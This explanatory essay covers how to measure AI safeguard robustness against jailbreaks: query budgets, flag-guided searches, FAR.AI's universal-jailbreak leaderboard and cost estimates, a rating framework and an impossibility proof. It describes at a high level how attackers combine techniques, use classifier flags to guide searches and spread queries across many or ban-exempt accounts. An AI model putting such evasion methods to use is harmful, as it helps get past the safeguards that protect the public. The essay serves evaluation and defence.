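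The query budget can greatly change a result. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16%, and at least one of 1,000 attacks would succeed 79% of the time. Real attacks aren't independent, but reporting the 2.3% without the limit of 15 attacks would still be badly misleading.

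A claim of robustness to flag-only search should also include how many flags lead to a ban and how many accounts the attackers had. Together, these numbers limit how many flagged queries the attackers can send, which may stop them long before they reach the query limit.

A robustness claim should also state the attackers' skill and how long they spent building tools beforehand, which for BPJ was months. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), first author of the BPJ paper, measures robustness by how long experts take to find a jailbreak. They took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and over six months the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. These times are for people who attack safeguards professionally.

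Finally, anyone claiming robustness has to define what counts as success on requests that the search did not use. Anthropic has counted how many of eight questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, while AISI measured the average technical detail in the answers. A jailbreak could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

A short statement can include all of this. **Every number in the following example is invented.**

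> In March, three engineers with experience of automated attacks tested version 4 of the classifier, using software they had spent ten weeks building. They saw only whether the classifier flagged each query. Each search could use up to two million queries, and succeeded if its jailbreak worked on at least 75 of 100 new requests, with up to ten tries at each. A jailbreak worked if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The engineers ran 20 searches with up to 500 ordinary accounts each, and the provider closed an account at its twentieth flag. None of these searches succeeded. Of 20 searches on accounts exempt from bans, 6 succeeded, after about 900,000 queries each. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

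On the ordinary accounts, each search could trigger at most $500 \times 20 = 10{,}000$ flags. If the classifier flagged half of the queries, a search would run out of accounts after about 20,000 queries, or 1% of the stated limit of two million. A developer who reported only that the classifier had withstood "searches of up to two million queries" would then exaggerate the test's length.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

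FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published a comparison of four companies' safeguards in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 mostly public techniques, such as role-play and text encodings. For each model, they ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

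An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in at least one domain, or 54 of 72. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, and ran the full set only for attacks that worked on at least half of those.

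| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Skill made a large difference on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 46% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. The expert used the same building blocks as the random search and had not tailored the attacks to any one model.

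#### The three-quarters bar

A high bar excludes attacks that work only on a few badly guarded requests, and it keeps a few ambiguous requests from deciding the result. But an attack can meet this bar without giving reliable help with a whole project. In the earlier toy model of a ten-step project, a 75% chance of success at each step gives about a 6% chance of finishing.

The bar was also stricter than it sounds, because the automated graders missed some successful answers. When the team compared them with human judgements on 600 examples, the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If that rate applied to every answer, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 55 on average and would fall below 54 about a third of the time. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

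The final 72 requests included the 32 that the researchers had used for screening, so only 40 were new. This probably made little difference, because nobody adjusted the attacks between stages. In a search that adjusts its attacks based on earlier results, the same overlap could inflate the score considerably.

#### The cost figures

The $58 and $278 are averages. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which implies they spent about $3,700 on Grok. They also estimated what an attacker would pay to find just one, by screening each candidate on eight requests and testing the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimates were $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. The exception was biology, where they found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

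FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. This doesn't match the full report, which found no universal attack on Grok in biology. The report counted an attack as universal if it met the threshold in a single domain.

All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The formula leaves out the cost of labour and of accounts lost to bans, so it works better for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost an outsider.

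### What zero successes can show

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks doesn't prove that none exists, but it does limit how common they can be. If each random attack has probability $p$ of being one, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent attacks is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

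The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n = 1{,}000$, the rule gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.3%.

That is well below the 1.8% measured on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the models do differ. But the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and if 0.3% of those worked, there would be more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The limit also covers only successes that the graders would recognise. If the graders recognised two-thirds of successes, the limit would rise to 0.45%.

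The $14,200 estimate relies on the same rule. Timm and colleagues replaced the zero successes with about three and calculated what an attacker would then spend on average. They describe the result as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but an attacker whose average cost was $14,200 would have roughly a 10% chance of succeeding within the first $1,420. The figure is also the same for every combination of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok in biology, so it can't show which of them is better defended.

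#### Searches that learn from failure

The rule of three bounds the success rate only for further attacks of the same kind. Someone who tries 1,000 random combinations on the six-dial lock will almost certainly fail and can correctly conclude that fewer than 0.3% of combinations open it, but someone who listens for clicks will open it in at most 60 tries.

In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, which do not change in response to the target. They left out methods such as BPJ because running a separate search against each target would have required too many resources across so many attacks and requests. They note that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. AISI's experiment with GPT-4.1-nano is consistent with this, since random text never succeeded but the guided search did.

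AISI paid $330 in query fees for its search against Constitutional Classifiers, about a fortieth of $14,200, so $14,200 shouldn't be taken as a minimum for every kind of attacker. But AISI attacked an older system and measured success differently, so its figure isn't an estimate of the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5. The leaderboard also didn't cover every manual attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, to help with cyberattacks.

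Testers have to count whole searches to bound the success rate of a search that learns. A failed search counts as one failure, even if it used 660,000 queries. The 20 failed searches in the invented statement would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 14%, and getting it below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. At $330 each, 59 searches would cost about $19,500 in fees, which a large developer could easily afford. The limit would still apply only to the software, budgets and classifier version tested.

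### Rating a jailbreak once someone has found it

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that get models to help with cyberattacks. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the draft to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

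The framework rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four scales:

| Scale | A rating of 0 | A rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | About as much help as the model gives without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
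| Ease of discovery | Needs very heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scales measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other ratings can move the overall result. Its baseline shifts as models improve, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar system, developed with its Glasswing partners, and Tom's Hardware notes the close resemblance.

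Flag-only search shows why discovery and deployment need separate ratings. AISI's tests concerned biology, which the framework doesn't cover, but the same scales would apply. The search cost little money but needed accounts exempt from bans, a requirement that puts ease of discovery at 0. Ease of deployment would be much higher, because the search produced a string of text that someone could add to many questions. The deployment rating might not reach 3, though, because AISI also needed a human-written jailbreak to stop the main model from refusing.

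If someone published the string, ease of discovery would rise from 0 to 3 without any change to the classifier. A rating therefore needs a date, and a developer can't treat a low one as permanent. Combining the two likelihood ratings would also hide the difference between a jailbreak that is hard to find but easy to use and one that is well known but needs an expert, since both might get the same total. The developer may have time to fix the first before it spreads, but if it does spread, many more people could use it than the second.

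### Vassilev's proof and the cost of a bypass

Some researchers argue that no test could show a guard to be completely secure. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, claims to prove that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will get past them. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

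The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Many of these are true, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, each of which outputs at most one prompt. Suppose a checker could verify at least one of these statements for every $n$. A program could then try every pair of a forbidden prompt and a possible proof until the checker accepted one, and output the prompt from that pair.

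This program only has to store a fixed set of instructions and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. For $n$ equal to one million, that is 20 bits. When $n is large enough, the program is far shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program so short can output. This contradiction means the checker can't verify the statement, even though it is true. A second theorem applies a similar argument to real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length.

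NIST announced the result in June 2026, after *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published it, and concluded that every AI system can be made to break its rules by some prompt. The proof doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The statements that the checker can't verify concern the length of programs, and a classifier can flag a prompt as harmful without computing the length of the shortest program that produces it. A guard that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, although it would be useless. If prompts have a maximum length, a finite list could in principle label them all correctly, although no computer could store it.

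*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no automatic guardrail for AI agents can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A guardrail can avoid one kind of mistake by making more of the other, so the invented statement includes a false-positive rate, which measures how often honest users' queries are flagged.

In practice, every useful classifier may well have a bypass, as AISI's record of breaking every model it has tested suggests. But we can't infer the cost of finding a bypass from the fact that one exists. Guessing the combination of a lock with 20 dials of ten digits each would cost around $25 quadrillion on average at a twentieth of a cent per try, about what AISI paid per query. If the lock clicked each time a dial was set correctly, finding the combination would cost at most ten cents.

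Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a bypass, so developers can still make the search harder. In NIST's announcement, he recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates and preparation for a quick recovery when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Developers have to measure whether they have achieved this, and the answer depends on the attacker's resources.

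### Exempt and ordinary accounts

A search on accounts exempt from bans tests the classifier itself. It shows whether an attacker can find a jailbreak using only the flags, and it can uncover weaknesses that a ban would have stopped the search from reaching. Developers need to know about these weaknesses because some attackers may avoid bans, for example by using stolen credentials or hiding among a reseller's customers.

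Testers who use ordinary accounts learn whether an attacker can finish the search before the provider stops it. They should record how many accounts they lose, how many queries each account sends before its ban, and whether the provider links the accounts. The provider's reviewers shouldn't know which accounts belong to the testers, because they may watch those accounts more closely than others.

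A developer who ran only the second kind of test couldn't tell whether the classifier or the bans had stopped the search. That would matter if the developer later relaxed its ban policy or sold the model through a cloud service with weaker monitoring. With only the first kind, the developer wouldn't know whether an outsider could carry out the attack.

In the invented statement, 6 of 20 searches succeeded on exempt accounts and none on ordinary ones, so the bans probably provided most of the protection. Each successful search took about 900,000 queries. If the classifier flagged half of them, the same search on ordinary accounts would need 22,500 accounts, 45 times as many as the testers had. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the bans would stop an attacker who can get that many accounts.

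Without running a second test, a provider could roughly estimate how many accounts an attacker needs by using the log of a search on ban-exempt accounts to work out when its rules would have closed each one. This might overstate the number, because an attacker who faced bans could choose queries less likely to be flagged. It might also understate the number, because the provider could link the accounts and close many at once.

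Neither kind of search test covers someone who gets a finished jailbreak from someone else. To test this case, the developer could take a jailbreak found on an exempt account, use it from a new ordinary account for a month and record how long the provider takes to notice. The jailbreak would set off few flags, so the result would depend mainly on checks that users can't see, such as Anthropic's self-assessment.
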